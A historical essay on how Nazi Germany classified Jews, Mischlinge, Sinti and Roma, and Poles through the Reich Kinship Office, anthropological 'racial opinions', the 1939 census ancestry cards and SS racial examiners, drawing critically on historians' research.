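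A ruling of this kind was called an "opinion" until September 1936 and a decision on descent after that. It counted as full proof, but the office could cancel or change it if new documents turned up. Ehrenreich estimates that the office issued more than 160,000 such rulings. He traced the outcome in 246 of the 523 case files he found in the federal archive, and in 103 files from the party's regional kinship office in Vienna.

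| Outcome | Reich Kinship Office | Vienna regional office |
|---|---|---|
| "German-blooded" or no objection | 126 (51%) | 17 (17%) |
| Mischling of the second degree | 19 (8%) | 11 (11%) |
| Mischling of the first degree | 60 (24%) | 41 (40%) |
| Jew | 37 (15%) | 25 (24%) |
| Other or inconclusive | 4 (2%) | 9 (9%) |

The figures cannot be scaled up to all 160,000 cases. They come from the files that survived in Berlin and from the start of the alphabet in Vienna, and Ehrenreich thinks that most of the Berlin cases with no result on file ended well for the person concerned. The figures still show that a referral was dangerous. Even in the more favourable sample, nearly half of those with a known outcome received a classification that restricted their lives.

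### Complaints to the ministry

A person who disputed a decision could complain to the Interior Ministry, which supervised the office, or seek a different legal father through a paternity suit. The Bundesarchiv records that the ministry overturned so many negative decisions that it came into conflict with the office.

Some of the reversals had little to do with evidence. One man claimed that his Jewish grandfather was not his father's real father. The ministry conceded that the record was ambiguous, but ordered the office to move him from the first to the second degree because he had been badly wounded in the last war and was especially deserving. The office made the same change for a teacher from Salzburg after an adjutant to the minister wrote that the teacher made "a good, and absolutely non-Jewish impression". Good connections did not always help. A retired general with an "Aryan" wife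 and the same adjutant's support was still classified as a Jew.

The office's staff resented the constant challenges. In a memorandum of about 1942, one of them proposed a rule that would make registry documents conclusive and bar any counter-evidence. The government apparently never adopted it.

A pending case could protect people from deportation as much as a favourable ruling. In June 1942 the office ruled that an author, Minni V., and her adult daughter were Jews. Her former husband, an early member of the Nazi party, asked for a review, and an official in Hitler's chancellery told the SS to take no measures against the two women until the ministry had decided. The ministry did not confirm the rulings until 14 February 1945, when the regime was close to collapse, and Ehrenreich thinks the family may have survived.

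A case of two full sisters shows how little the records could constrain a decision. The office first found that the evidence did not rule out that their father was a Jew. One sister was sent to the occupied East, where she probably died. After Winifred Wagner, Richard Wagner's daughter-in-law, intervened for the other sister, the office concluded that the evidence did rule it out.

### Films, registers and index cards

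The office also collected genealogical data on people nobody had referred to it. In July 1936 it announced that it would photograph every church book that predated civil registration and had no duplicate. It kept the films in Berlin and moved them in 1943 and 1944 to a potash mine near Staßfurt. According to the Bundesarchiv, the security police, state offices and the compulsory national association of Jews had orders to hand over Jewish registers of births, marriages and deaths. In 1939 the office turned the Jewish community's archive in Berlin into one of its branches.

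The staff built card files from these and other sources. Gercke had brought his private collection of almost 400,000 cards with him. During 1937 the stock rose from 904,125 to 1,033,220 cards. A card typically gave a person's occupation and dates of birth, marriage and death, and the staff arranged the cards by extended family where possible. The office also kept the official card index of Jews and Mischlinge. Officials could look up a surname there, but the same name often occurred in both Jewish and non-Jewish families, so a match was only a reason to look further.

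Mayer's staff wanted to make this research unnecessary. Under a law of November 1937, registrars had to open a family book for each new marriage, listing the couple's ancestors and descendants. The office expected that in about thirty years these books would show the racial category of most people in the Reich. Proof of ancestry would then have become a recorded category that any official could look up, much like the ethnicity on a Chinese identity card.

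The data outlasted the office. In the last months of the war, a firm from Duisburg filmed Jewish registers at a castle in Thuringia and saved the films when the war ended. Family historians can now use these films, and many of the church-book films, in archives. The federal archive keeps the ancestry cards from the 1939 census with the office's remaining papers.

### Why it worked

With a staff of 142, the Reich Kinship Office could not have classified the nation without some 30,000 parishes, the registrars and every employer with a personnel file. Ehrenreich's main argument is that the people involved complied on a massive scale because the system suited them. He writes that many Germans wanted to believe science had proved racist ideas, because this gave them a respectable reason for policies they profited from.

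Ehrenreich gives a good deal of evidence that people profited from the requirement to prove ancestry. Genealogists gained customers and prestige. Banks, a metalworking firm and a shoe factory gave away blank family trees as advertising. One church official in Brandenburg was earning 250 to 300 marks a month from selling extracts. Clergy complained about the workload and the fees, but hardly ever about the purpose. The office and the SS jointly searched for negligent or deliberately false church documents and found eight cases in five and a half years, four of which clearly pointed to an attempt to hide Jewish ancestry. Ehrenreich also read about 500 letters from members of the public. The writers asked for help or complained about costs, and virtually nobody questioned the requirement.

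The letters are weaker evidence than they seem, because people who rejected the racial laws had good reason not to write to the office that enforced them. Successful forgeries would not show up in its files either, and the family of Helmut Schmidt, the later chancellor, used one without being caught. Ehrenreich replies that fear cannot explain the silence, since churchmen openly protested against mass sterilisation and the killing of disabled people. This argument is persuasive for the churches as institutions, but less so for a clerk with a family. Baruah-Young describes the pressures on such people, who risked a reputation as a "friend of the Jews" if they were friendly to a Jewish colleague, and whose children brought family-tree exercises home from school.

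Compliance was also slower than Ehrenreich's summary suggests. In August 1936, more than three years after the civil service law, the Interior Minister had to issue a secret order for the missing questionnaires on officials' spouses. His ministry then lowered the standard. It is clear from the files that people did what the system needed. Their reasons probably ranged from conviction and self-interest to habit and fear, but the files are not enough to determine how common each was.

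In *Determining ‘People of German Blood’, ‘Jews’ and ‘Mischlinge’* (2006), the historian Thomas Pegelow, who later published as Pegelow Kaplan, examines the same office from the perspective of the people it classified. He treats the imposition of racial categories as a form of violence through language. He argues that the categories were never fixed, because the staff constantly remade them in their work and dealings with desperate petitioners.

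Ehrenreich's files support much of this. Petitioners argued that they descended from "judaised Aryans", that a clerk had misspelt a surname, or that their mother's lover was their real father. Officials invented wordings to fit the results, describing some people as "valid as German-blooded", and the Vienna office ruled that others were "at worst" Mischlinge of the second degree. But petitioners mostly fought over which category they belonged in, and the grandparent count at the core of the 1935 decree did not change. The remaking took place in borderline cases, where the evidence about a father or a congregation was open to dispute.

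Pegelow also argues that the SS and police increasingly undermined the office with their growing power and more radical language. This fits the cases in which the police acted before the office had decided. In June 1942 a genealogist reported that the Stuttgart police had imprisoned his client's aunt, whom the investigators needed to examine, and a month later he asked whether somebody might telephone the Gestapo. But the office was not always more lenient than the police. In 1944 it insisted on treating the daughter of a Jewish woman and a former Egyptian consual as a full Jew, although both the Gestapo and Vienna's police chief had questioned this. In the same year the Vienna regional office learned that a 22-year-old man whose descent it was investigating had already been deported to Auschwitz. It kept his file open because his "Aryan" girlfriend was pregnant and the child would have to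 be classified.

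## 1934 to 1945: Physical examinations in doubtful cases

The Reich Kinship Office could not settle every case from church books. Some entries named no father, or named one whom the mother, the child or an official disputed. An Interior Ministry decree of 24 April 1934 let authorities order a racial opinion on such people from an anthropological institute. According to Teschler-Nicola, they could do so if a person's legal and biological descent seemed to differ, or if documents and other evidence were not enough to decide the case.

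An illegitimate child might have no recorded father, or only a man who had paid maintenance. A foundling had no recorded parents. A married woman's child was legally her husband's, but somebody might claim that she had committed adultery. Other people lacked papers, such as a father and son from Turkey who could not document their ancestry. Officials ordered examinations above all when they suspected Jewish descent.

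Reche, who had introduced resemblance reports in the Viennese courts, recommended racial opinions to the Reich Kinship Office in February 1935 as a way of keeping "Jewish blood" out of the German people. According to *The Loyal Genetic Doctor, Otmar Freiherr von Verschuer* (Weiss, 2013), the office had accredited a first group of eight institutes by May 1936. One was the Frankfurt institute of Verschuer, a geneticist who conceded two years later that no known characteristic identified Jews with certainty. Weiss found 247 racial opinions from Frankfurt. If all eight institutes had written that many, the total would be about 2,000, or little more than 1 per cent of the office's estimated 160,000 rulings. The true share may be higher, because other examiners joined later, but physical examination was clearly the exception.

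### What the examiner did

The Natural History Museum in Vienna kept the working papers of one examiner, Josef Wastl, who ran its anthropology department. He had known the method from the beginning. An obituary by Jungwirth records that he helped with Reche's first court examinations in 1926, as a part-time assistant at the university. Teschler-Nicola and Berner, in *Die Anthropologische Abteilung des Naturhistorischen Museums in der NS-Zeit*, describe the three parts of his examination:

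1. He recorded the shape and measurements of the face, head, hands and feet, along with height and skin colour.
2. He took prints of the fingers and palms and analysed them.
3. He had the person photographed, to document the traits and support his conclusions.

The official procedure compared 120 to 130 traits, including fingertip ridges, palms, ears, nose, lips and hair. The examiner needed the same information about the mother and the possible fathers, and might turn to other relatives if a parent was dead or abroad. An undated photograph in the Holocaust Encyclopedia shows an ear being measured at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Anthropology in Berlin, the leading institute in the field. Wastl charged up to 400 marks, about two months' wages for a junior office worker, but waived the fee for some very poor people. Unlike other examiners, he did not use blood groups, the one trait with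 known rules of inheritance.

Examiners preparing racial opinions often never saw the alleged father and had only an amateur photograph of him. A black-and-white snapshot does not show fingertip ridges, palm lines or eye colour, and it gives no reliable measurements, so examiners could not use much of the list of traits for him. Harrasser, Weninger's assistant in Vienna, had recommended amateur photographs in 1932, but for comparing the parents as children with their own child at a similar age.

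### The category came from the records

The examiner normally had to say whether the person was probably descended from the legal father, whether there was reason to believe another man was the father, and what "racial" traits the person showed.

The first two questions are ordinary paternity questions, and the examinations relied mainly on them. The examiner compared the person with a possible parent whose category the office already knew from the records. If a woman's nose and ears resembled those of the non-Jewish lodger more than those of her mother's Jewish husband, the examiner could conclude that the lodger was her father. The office had classified the lodger as "of German blood" from his grandparents' baptismal entries.

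A finding about the father could change a person's number of Jewish grandparents by up to two. The table applies the rules of the 1935 decree to people who had no Jewish spouse and did not belong to a Jewish congregation.

| Mother's Jewish parents | Legal father's Jewish parents | Category on paper | Category with a non-Jewish father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | Jew | Mischling of the first degree |
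| One | Two | Jew | Mischling of the second degree |
| None | Two | Mischling of the first degree | "Of German or related blood" |
| None | One | Mischling of the second degree | "Of German or related blood" |

Because of the office's presumptions about unknown fathers, a non-Jewish woman's child only had to show that the Jewish husband was not the father, while a Jewish woman's child had to argue that a particular non-Jewish man was the father.

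So the children of non-Jewish mothers relied on an inference from unlikeness, which the Austrian Supreme Court had questioned in 1928. Nobody had answered the court's objection since, and a person's category now depended on this inference.

The office ranked genealogical proof of ancestry above a racial opinion based on a physical examination. Weiss reports that it overruled Josef Mengele on this principle in one case. Mengele, later notorious as a camp doctor at Auschwitz, was then Verschuer's assistant in Frankfurt and wrote some of the institute's opinions.

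### No trait to look for

Only the third question, about "racial" traits, required the examiner to find a category in the body itself. According to Teschler-Nicola's summary, Kröner concludes in *Von der Vaterschaftsbestimmung zum Rassegutachten* that this part of the opinion was irrelevant to deciding on Jewish descent. There was no trait specific to Jews that even a trained eye could have identified.

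This problem was worst for foundlings, because the examiner had no possible parent to compare them with. Only the third question remained, and it had no sound answer. Yet the decree named foundlings among the people for whom the examination was particularly meant.

Reche had believed otherwise. When the Viennese judge Rolleder asked him in 1930 for the simplest kind of case, he answered that a child of one African and one Central European parent must always be recognisable. He added that careful examination would reveal other "racial mixtures" too. The second claim does not follow from the first, because skin colour differs a great deal on average between Central Africa and Central Europe, while the anthropologists knew of no comparable difference between Jews and their non-Jewish neighbours. The Frankfurt examiners did get some questions of the first type. Three of the files that Weiss cites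 concerned possible African ancestry, and in a fourth the authorities suspected that the person was part "Gypsy".

Historians disagree about how to describe this work. Ehrenreich argues that Verschuer's opinions were unscientific even by the standards of the time, and Kröner has suggested that German examiners were less scientific than Austrian ones. Weiss is wary of the word "pseudoscience" because historians of science have found it so hard to distinguish from science. She and Ehrenreich argued the point in the letters pages of the *American Historical Review* in 2012. The disagreement looks smaller when the three questions are considered separately. The examiners had a weak method for answering the paternity questions, which had true answers, but no method for answering the question about "Jewish" traits.

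Verschuer may have hoped to find a test for descent, which the examiners lacked. During the war he and Mengele studied what they called "specific proteins", using blood from prisoners at Auschwitz. A protein that differed by descent would have provided such a test. In her conference paper *Racial Certificates and "Jewish Racial Traits"* (2013), Weiss asks whether their duties as racial experts help explain why they began this research. The motive is plausible, but she poses it as a question, and historians have revised their account of the project's aims more than once.

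### Frankfurt, Vienna and Munich

The Frankfurt opinions survived by luck, because the regional kinship office had rooms in the same building as Verschuer's institute and its head asked for the institute's whole collection of 538 descent reports. Of these, 242 were racial opinions, and Weiss found five more elsewhere. Verschuer's successor, Heinrich Wilhelm Kranz, completed about a tenth of the 242. Before Weiss's study, historians had discussed only three of the 247.

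One of the three concerned Heinz Alexander, an architect whom prosecutors charged with *Rassenschande* ("racial defilement"), the Nazi term for sexual relations between Jews and non-Jews. The defendant's descent was an element of this crime, so the racial opinion bore directly on guilt. The correspondence with the prosecutor dates from July and August 1937, and the court gave judgment on 14 September. An expert witness's work ordinarily ended with the ruling, but a month later Verschuer wrote to the Justice Minister about the decision. The matter also reached Walter Gross, head of the Nazi party's Office of Racial Policy, who replied to Verschuer in May 1938.

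Sources differ on the number of racial opinions written at the Natural History Museum in Vienna. The museum's own report lists 89, while *Anthropology during National Socialism Times* (Teschler-Nicola, Stuhlpfarrer and colleagues, 2003) refers to more than 100. *Records of the Department of Anthropology of the Natural History Museum Vienna*, an archive description from the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI), lists files of opinions numbered up to 250. The highest figure may include ordinary paternity cases, since about 1,300 opinions of all kinds survive in the museum from 1938 to 1968. Wastl said he had been writing racial opinions since 1941. He wrote them for the Reich Kinship Office, its Croatian counterpart in Zagreb and Austrian courts.

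Pegelow Kaplan's *In the Interest of the Volk…* examines the files of 127 suits over descent in Munich's superior courts. It leaves out several hundred others that arose from divorces, child support disputes or suits by the legal father alone. Only 10 of the 127 suits clearly involved litigants whom the regime had initially classed as Jews or Mischlinge. Some of the other 117 may also have had to do with racial law, because many files are fragments and the archive has gaps. The files therefore cannot provide a success rate for persecuted litigants, and ten cases would be too few even if their outcomes were all clear.

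None of these collections is a sample of all examinations. Frankfurt's is the most complete for one institute, Vienna's contains one man's work, and only a remnant of Munich's survives. They are better evidence of how the procedure worked than of how often it helped or harmed people.

### The law of April 1938 and the case of Erna Pfleger

A racial opinion could identify one man as a person's father while another man remained the father in law. Until 1938 only a husband could challenge the legitimacy of a child born in his marriage, and he had to do so within a year of learning of the birth. If he did nothing, he remained the legal father, and the child could not sue to change this.

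A family law of 12 April 1938 let public prosecutors challenge a child's legitimacy after the husband's deadline had passed or he had died, if they thought this was in the public interest or the child's interest. The law also obliged the parties and witnesses in descent disputes to submit to racial examinations and blood tests. The state could now ask a court to rule that a person's "German" legal father was not the biological father, and a person with a Jewish legal father could ask the prosecutor to seek the same ruling.

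Illegitimate children had another route, the "status suit", which Germany's highest court had allowed. Erna Pfleger, a pseudonym that Pegelow Kaplan chose to comply with German data protection law, apparently used it against a defendant named Tulpe. Her file at Munich's superior court opens on 20 August 1937. The judges held a public hearing in January 1938, and in March a local court in Cologne sent them papers. In July 1940 Pfleger wrote to Theodor Mollison, the professor of anthropology in Munich. The Reich Kinship Office issued its decision on descent on 23 October, and the court gave judgment on 29 January 1941, almost three and a half years after the file was opened.

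In another Munich suit, Mueller v. Fuchs, most of the time was spent waiting for the anthropologists' report. The case reached the superior court from the small town of Pfaffenhofen in August 1939. The university's institute of forensic medicine reported in January 1940, and in March the Reich Kinship Office wrote to the anthropological institute. The anthropologists sent the court their five-page report on 4 July 1941, more than fifteen months later. The court ruled in September.

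Suits by prosecutors could move much faster. The one against Rachel Cohn took four weeks from its first recorded hearing to judgment, in November and December 1940. In 1943 the prosecutor sued over the descent of Elisabeth Ruhe, and the expert was Hella Pöch, the former volunteer at the Vienna institute. The title of her opinion described it as a "racial classification", which was more than a finding on fatherhood. The Munich court was still deciding such suits in December 1944. In January 1945 Germany's highest court ruled on another suit, which the prosecutor had begun two years earlier.

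### Claims of adultery

Under the racial laws, a mother with a Jewish husband had a strong reason to confess falsely to adultery. If she convinced the office that her child's father was a non-Jewish neighbour, the child might keep a job, marry or, later, escape deportation. It helped if the neighbour was dead, because he could not deny the affair and the examiner would have only a photograph of him.

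The weak method gave examiners considerable freedom. Teschler-Nicola points out that anthropologists had not agreed on a procedure and that the photographs left room for personal judgement. An examiner could find a resemblance, deny it or decline to give an opinion, and dishonesty was hard to detect, whether it helped or harmed the person examined.

Some experts declined. In May 1937 Josef Weninger refused a request for "such a document", although his institute was still doing paternity work for the courts. On 8 June 1938, three months after Germany annexed Austria, he told a Viennese court that he would have to stop his expert work for some time because his schedule had changed. On the same day another court swore in his assistant Eberhard Geyer, a Nazi party member, as a permanent expert. Weninger lost his post within three months because of his marriage.

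Wolfgang Abel, an anthropologist at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, said decades later that neither he nor Eugen Fischer, its director, had ever wanted to write racial opinions. According to Abel, Fischer had offered to train the Reich Kinship Office's own staff instead, but the office refused. Weiss generally distrusts what these men said after the war, but thinks that Abel may have been telling the truth here. Even if he was, that would not show that they objected to the purpose of the opinions. Writing them took time away from research, and in 1936 Fischer had praised the Marienfeld survey as useful for deciding who was "Aryan".

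In his denazification file, Wastl said he had worked to get Mischlinge classed as "Aryans" and Jews classed as Mischlinge, as far as this was scientifically defensible. He enclosed letters from people he had examined. Fischer had attacked one of his opinions, criticising his methods and his long list of traits and denying that he was competent to write such reports. Horst Seidler and Andreas Rett, who first studied these records in 1982, thought Wastl might have been trying to help. Teschler-Nicola and Berner leave the matter open, since his quarrel with Fischer could equally have been about science or money.

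The letters are poor evidence because people whom Wastl had classed as Jews were much less likely to be alive in 1945 to write one, and any who were had no reason to recommend him. His other work also counts against him, since in September 1939 he led the measuring of 440 Jewish men whom the regime was holding in Vienna's stadium before deporting them to Buchenwald. He may still have helped particular people, but his own account cannot establish that he did so as a rule. German officials had accused Austrian anthropologists in general of writing too many opinions in favour of Jews, and after the war Austrians repeated the accusation to the anthropologists' credit. Kröner rejects this wider story as a legend.

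The clearest case of officials using discretion on a large scale comes from the occupied Netherlands. In January 1941 the Germans ordered everybody there with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Doubtful cases went to an office in The Hague under Hans Calmeyer, a lawyer from Osnabrück rather than an anthropologist. Petitioners brought baptismal papers, family trees and stories of adultery, many of them false, and their lawyers learned what the office would accept. Calmeyer approved many claims he had reason to doubt. His office handled roughly 5,000 petitions and granted a better category in about six out of ten. Petitioners were protected from deportation while their cases were pending.

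Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, honoured Calmeyer in 1992 as one of the Righteous Among the Nations. Historians still argue about how much of his leniency was rescue. He rejected some 2,000 people, and those he classed as full Jews lost their protection. His record does show how far the result depended on the person deciding, because the evidence seldom forced an official to accept or reject a story of adultery.

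### Experts again after 1945

Without the third question, an examination produced an ordinary paternity report, which the courts still wanted. In April 1947, while Hesse was under American occupation, its government dealt with Verschuer's permission to write these reports. According to Weiss, the Americans had allowed him to write them.

Verschuer also tried to return to a chair in Frankfurt. Weiss (2004), in *Humangenetik und Politik als wechselseitige Ressourcen*, found letters about him from 21 foreign scientists in nine countries, and the great majority supported his appointment. The British geneticist Ronald Fisher wrote that Verschuer was a good scientist who had been forced to work in difficult conditions. The geneticists Hermann Muller, Gunnar Dahlberg and Lionel Penrose had reservations, but only Penrose suggested that Verschuer's work was unscientific. Richard Goldschmidt also wrote,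 a Jewish émigré who had lost his post as a director in the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. In 1951 Verschuer became professor of human genetics in Münster.

In Vienna, Weninger returned to his chair in 1945. Karl Tuppa and Dora Maria Kahlich-Koenner had written racial opinions for the Reich Kinship Office at the university institute. In 1951 each published an article on using the Essen-Möller formula, and hers drew on experience with Viennese paternity examinations.

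Wastl lost his museum post in 1945. The authorities classed him as a lesser offender and retired him in 1948. In 1949 his former colleague Robert Routil, who had helped him measure prisoners of war, opened an exhibition at the museum called "Mankind, One Family", intended to refute Nazi racial theory. That year Wastl became a permanent sworn court expert on human heredity. He wrote paternity opinions until he died, and the museum's collection of them runs to 1968. When Teschler-Nicola and Berner catalogued it in 1998, they noted that courts still occasionally ordered such reports.

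## 1936 to 1945: Classifying whole populations

The Reich Kinship Office and the institutes that wrote racial opinions examined people individually, and only after an authority had questioned their descent. Other German offices set out to classify everyone in a group or territory. They did this to the Sinti and Roma, every household in the Reich and much of the population of occupied Poland, using a different kind of evidence each time.

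### Ritter's research centre

The Sinti and Roma are Romani peoples, and Sinti families had lived in German-speaking countries for centuries. Most were Christians, so baptismal records did not usually distinguish them from their neighbours, and officials could not classify them by their grandparents' religion as they did Jews. *A comprehensive assessment*, an online exhibition text about the persecution, describes how the regime used racial research to bring them under the Nuremberg Laws.

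Robert Ritter, a physician and child psychiatrist, took charge of this work in June 1936, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Formation of the Center for Research on Racial Hygiene and Demographic Biology*. His Racial Hygiene Research Centre in Berlin had a small staff and a target population of about 30,000 people in Germany, a figure given in German History in Documents and Images' *Professor Robert Ritter, Head of the Racial Hygiene Research Center*. The team drew up family trees, collected criminal records, measured heads and bodies, took blood and hair samples and thousands of photographs, and made casts of some people's faces.

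The genealogies depended on what people told the team about their relatives. According to USHMM's *Dr. Robert Ritter and Eva Justin examine a young boy*, the researchers gathered this information from early 1938 at meeting places, in detention centres and in the camps where the authorities were forcing Romani families to live. They sometimes offered small sums of money and sometimes threatened people with arrest or a concentration camp.

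EHRI's *Tracing the Dislocation of a Sinti Family in a Genocidal Context* follows one family through the centre's files. On 13 April 1938 the anthropologist Adolf Würth registered Peter Meinhardt, a violinist and First World War veteran, in Karlsruhe with his wife Eva Weiss and their children Hermann and Josef. Hermann told a court in 1964 that the authorities had summoned them family by family to an official building on the market square. They went one by one into a room where a man with a young female assistant determined their hair colour by comparing it with samples, then the shape of their head and nose and the colour of their eyes. The man knew some of their nicknames and some words of their language.

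After 26 years, Hermann Meinhardt misremembered the year and the name of the office, but the centre's registration cards confirm that the examination took place. The cards also help to explain how Würth knew so much. He worked closely with the local criminal police, who had photographed Peter Meinhardt for their files in January 1928. In the mid-1930s the city had forced many Sinti families into the district where the Meinhardts lived. Most of the people Würth examined were therefore people the police already called "Gypsies", the regime's word. A hair sample could not show whether the police were right, since many other people in Karlsruhe had dark hair. Würth's main contribution was to link the people on the police lists to their parents, cousins and children, which turned a police label into a hereditary one.

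Peter's older brother Bernhard lived across the Rhine in Alsace, which was French between the wars. The French authorities classed him as a "nomad" and made him carry a booklet with his body measurements. The French category was based on his itinerant way of life and Würth's on descent, so two brothers with the same parents belonged to different official groups. France interned Bernhard's family in 1940, and he escaped from the camps twice.

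On 8 December 1938 Himmler ordered the centre to assess all Sinti and Roma in the Reich, in close cooperation with the SS and police. The police were to establish each person's "racial affinity" on the basis of Ritter's opinions, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German website for history teaching. The centre had produced about 24,000 opinions by the end of 1944. If the estimate of 30,000 is right and covers roughly the same territory, Ritter's staff assessed about four in five of the people they sought.

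The main categories were "Gypsy" and "Gypsy of mixed blood", with a separate label for "non-Gypsies". The police divided people "of mixed blood" further, according to whether their ancestry was supposedly mostly "Gypsy", half German or mostly German. The scale resembled the one for Jews, under which a person with one Jewish grandparent had more rights than a person with three. But for Sinti and Roma, a larger share of German ancestry could make a person more suspect, because Ritter and the police regarded those "of mixed blood" as hereditary criminals and vagrants and as a particular danger to the German people.

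The researchers and the police worked together on the first mass deportation. On 27 April 1940 the SS leadership ordered the police to deport 2,500 "Gypsies" from western Germany to the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that Germany had not annexed. Würth attended the police meetings that prepared the transports. In mid-May the Karlsruhe police summoned the Meinhardts, took their papers and gave them a card marked "Zigeunermischlinge" ("Gypsy mongrels"). Then they drove the family to Hohenasperg prison with only the clothes they were wearing. There Würth examined the arrested families again and selected people for deportation by the centre's criteria. Eight days later the Meinhardts were on their way to Poland.

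Peter Meinhardt disappeared soon afterwards. His wife and both children survived forced labour and returned to Karlsruhe. Historians estimate that only about a fifth of the Sinti deported to the General Government survived the war. In the spring of 1943 the police deported the Sinti and Roma who remained in the Reich to Auschwitz-Birkenau. Ritter's assistant Eva Justin had studied Romani children in a Catholic home in Mulfingen for her dissertation, and the authorities deported them to Auschwitz too.

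One surviving opinion with Ritter's signature is marked "Evak." in the bottom left corner, short for "evacuated", the official euphemism for deportation. Ritter continued to work in psychiatry after the war. In September 1981, survivors and activists seized the centre's papers from a basement at the University of Tübingen and handed them to the Federal Archives.

### The census of 17 May 1939

Ritter's team spent years on a few tens of thousands of people, whereas the Reich Statistical Office used a census to ask the whole population about Jewish ancestry on a single day. The government had planned the census for 1938 but postponed it when Germany annexed Austria.

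Each household received a supplementary card on descent and education along with the ordinary form. According to Tracing the Past, an organisation that publishes data on victims of Nazi persecution, the head of the household had to state for every resident whether each of the four grandparents was Jewish. Nobody had to attach a baptismal record. The authorities threatened heavy penalties for false answers and promised to keep true ones confidential. Householders returned the card in a sealed envelope, and officials assured them that its use would be purely statistical. JTA's *Reich Carrying Out Census of Jewish Blood*, a news report of the time, said that people had to answer "according to his soul and conscience" under threat of prison, and that some in the regime believed "contamination" by Jewish blood to be far more profound than most Germans realised.

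The results did not support this. Zimmermann's *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung* compares the published totals with the cards that survive in the German Federal Archives.

| Category under the racial laws | Official result | On surviving cards | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jew (at least three Jewish grandparents) | 233,646 | 203,765 | 87% |
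| Mischling of the first degree | 52,005 | 45,982 | 88% |
| Mischling of the second degree | 32,669 | 27,784 | 85% |
| Total | 318,320 | 277,531 | 87% |

The regime found fewer than 85,000 Mischlinge in a population of about 79 million. The true number was probably higher. Families that were hiding a Jewish grandparent, as Helmut Schmidt's was, had good reason to answer no, and nothing on the card would have shown that the answer was false.

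Despite the promise of purely statistical use, the cards of households in which anyone had a Jewish grandparent went to the police registration offices after the statisticians had finished with them. They were available there from April or May 1941. During 1942 they reached the Reich Kinship Office, which kept the official index of Jews and Mischlinge.

The cards list about 130,000 households with names, birth dates, birthplaces, addresses and university degrees. Because each card covers a whole household, they also name 126,599 people who had no Jewish grandparent but lived with someone who did, nearly a third of everyone recorded. They do not show how household members were related. Most cards for Thuringia and the Rhineland are missing, and air raids destroyed some of the others.

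After the war, the Jewish community in East Berlin used the surviving cards to answer individual enquiries. Since 2001, researchers have been able to search them in a database at the Federal Archives. For many of the people listed, the address of May 1939 was the last they had chosen freely, so the cards are an important source for relatives and for memorial books.

### Did punched cards find the victims?

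Statisticians processed the census with punched-card machines from Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary. A clerk punched a hole for each answer at a fixed position on a card, a sorter separated the cards by the position of the hole, and a tabulator counted them. USHMM's *Locating the Victims* reproduces a photograph from the 1933 census showing a board with instructions for operators to use the number 3 in one column for Jews.

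Black, in *IBM and the Holocaust*, gives these machines a central part in the genocide. He writes that IBM's systems allowed Hitler "to automate his persecution of the Jews", and that they explain how the Nazis found people across Europe so quickly and accurately. His claim covers registrations, the tracing of ancestry and the camps' forced labour as well as the census. Aly and Roth, in *The Nazi Census*, first published in German in 1984, put more weight on the statisticians. In their account, the state gathered data on minorities in the name of security, with disastrous results later for the people described.

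Luebke and Milton (1994), in *Locating the victim*, examined census-taking, tabulation technology and persecution together. Kistermann (1997), in *Locating the victims*, described how the machines worked and what the censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 required of them, to rebut the argument that the authorities had used census results in the Holocaust. His subtitle refers to the "nonrole" of punched cards. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum also rejects the idea that finding victims depended on modern technology. It says the government could use the machines to learn how many Jews lived in a particular city, but that the Germans and their collaborators found individuals through Jewish community lists, parish books for converts, tax and police records, and the knowledge of local people.

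Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between counting Jews and finding them. Dehomag's machines counted Jews, and the totals could help officials plan. But to arrest someone, the police needed a name and address, which in the 1939 census were on paper cards that a clerk could read without a machine.

It is harder to settle whether the police used the paper cards for deportations. Zimmermann considers it unlikely, because the cards reached the registration offices only in the spring of 1941 and the Reich Kinship Office in 1942. He notes individual breaches of statistical secrecy, but says nobody has proved that the cards were used to prepare the deportations. His argument about dates is not conclusive, because large-scale deportations from Germany began in October 1941, several months after the cards reached the registration offices.

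A better reason for doubt is that the police hardly needed the census cards. By then the addresses were more than two years old, and many Jews had emigrated or been forced to move. The police had their own registers and could demand lists from the compulsory national association of Jews. The census added the most information about converts and people with one or two Jewish grandparents, whom no congregation listed, but the regime mostly did not deport the Mischlinge among them. The case that punched cards were used to locate Jews in Germany is therefore weak, and it remains unproven that the paper cards were. This does not refute Black's claims about other uses of the machines, which need their own evidence.

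### The SS racial examiners in Poland

In October 1939 Hitler put Himmler in charge of resettling the Polish territory that Germany had annexed. Himmler wanted to bring in ethnic Germans from eastern Europe and remove most of the Poles, but keep any who had "good blood". In September 1940 he estimated their number at about a million. Parish books were no use for finding them, because he wanted to judge people's value as breeding stock, not their religion or even their nationality. He believed that trained men could see that value.

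The men came from the SS Race and Settlement Main Office, which had been examining SS recruits and their future wives since the early 1930s. The anthropologist Bruno K. Schultz developed its criteria for physical traits, according to a biographical note from USHMM. Isabel Heinemann (2006), in *Deutsches Blut*, describes how the office began using its recruitment test on civilians. The examiner filled in a card with 21 traits, among them height, eye and hair colour, head shape, cheekbones and the fold of the eyelid. He condensed them into a "race formula" of numbers and letters. The formula 7 a A I, for example, meant a very good build and a "purely Nordic" appearance. The formula determined which of four groups the person belonged to, called RuS I to RuS IV after the office's German initials.

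| Group | Ethnic German settler | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| RuS I and II | Farm in the annexed territory | Transfer to Germany for "re-Germanisation" |
| RuS III | Farm in the annexed territory, as just suitable | Borderline if marked III+, otherwise rejected |
| RuS IV | Dependent work in Germany | Rejected |
| RuS IV f ("alien") | Return to the country of origin, or deportation to the General Government | Rejected |

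A person's fate depended on nationality as well as racial grade. The SS sorted people by nationality into "Germans" and "Poles" before examining them. An ethnic German in group III was supposed to receive a farm, while a Pole with the same grade could lose one. The SS also changed which grades qualified for land. Under the first instructions, of October 1939, settlers in group III were to go to Germany rather than receive land, and those in group IV were to return to their countries of origin.

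#### Ten minutes a person

Fifteen examiners were available for the ethnic Germans at the end of 1939, six of them in Posen (Poznań). By September 1940 there were 26. A family took three to four hours to pass through the whole reception process, which also involved police, labour, health and interior ministry officials. No record gives the length of the racial examination itself, but it can be roughly estimated. The Posen office had examined 55,600 people from Estonia and Latvia by late March 1940, about 160 days after the first arrivals. If six examiners did all the work without a day off, each saw nearly 60 people a day, or one every ten minutes in a ten-hour day. At Marienfeld the eight Viennese researchers had examined about 40 people a day between them.

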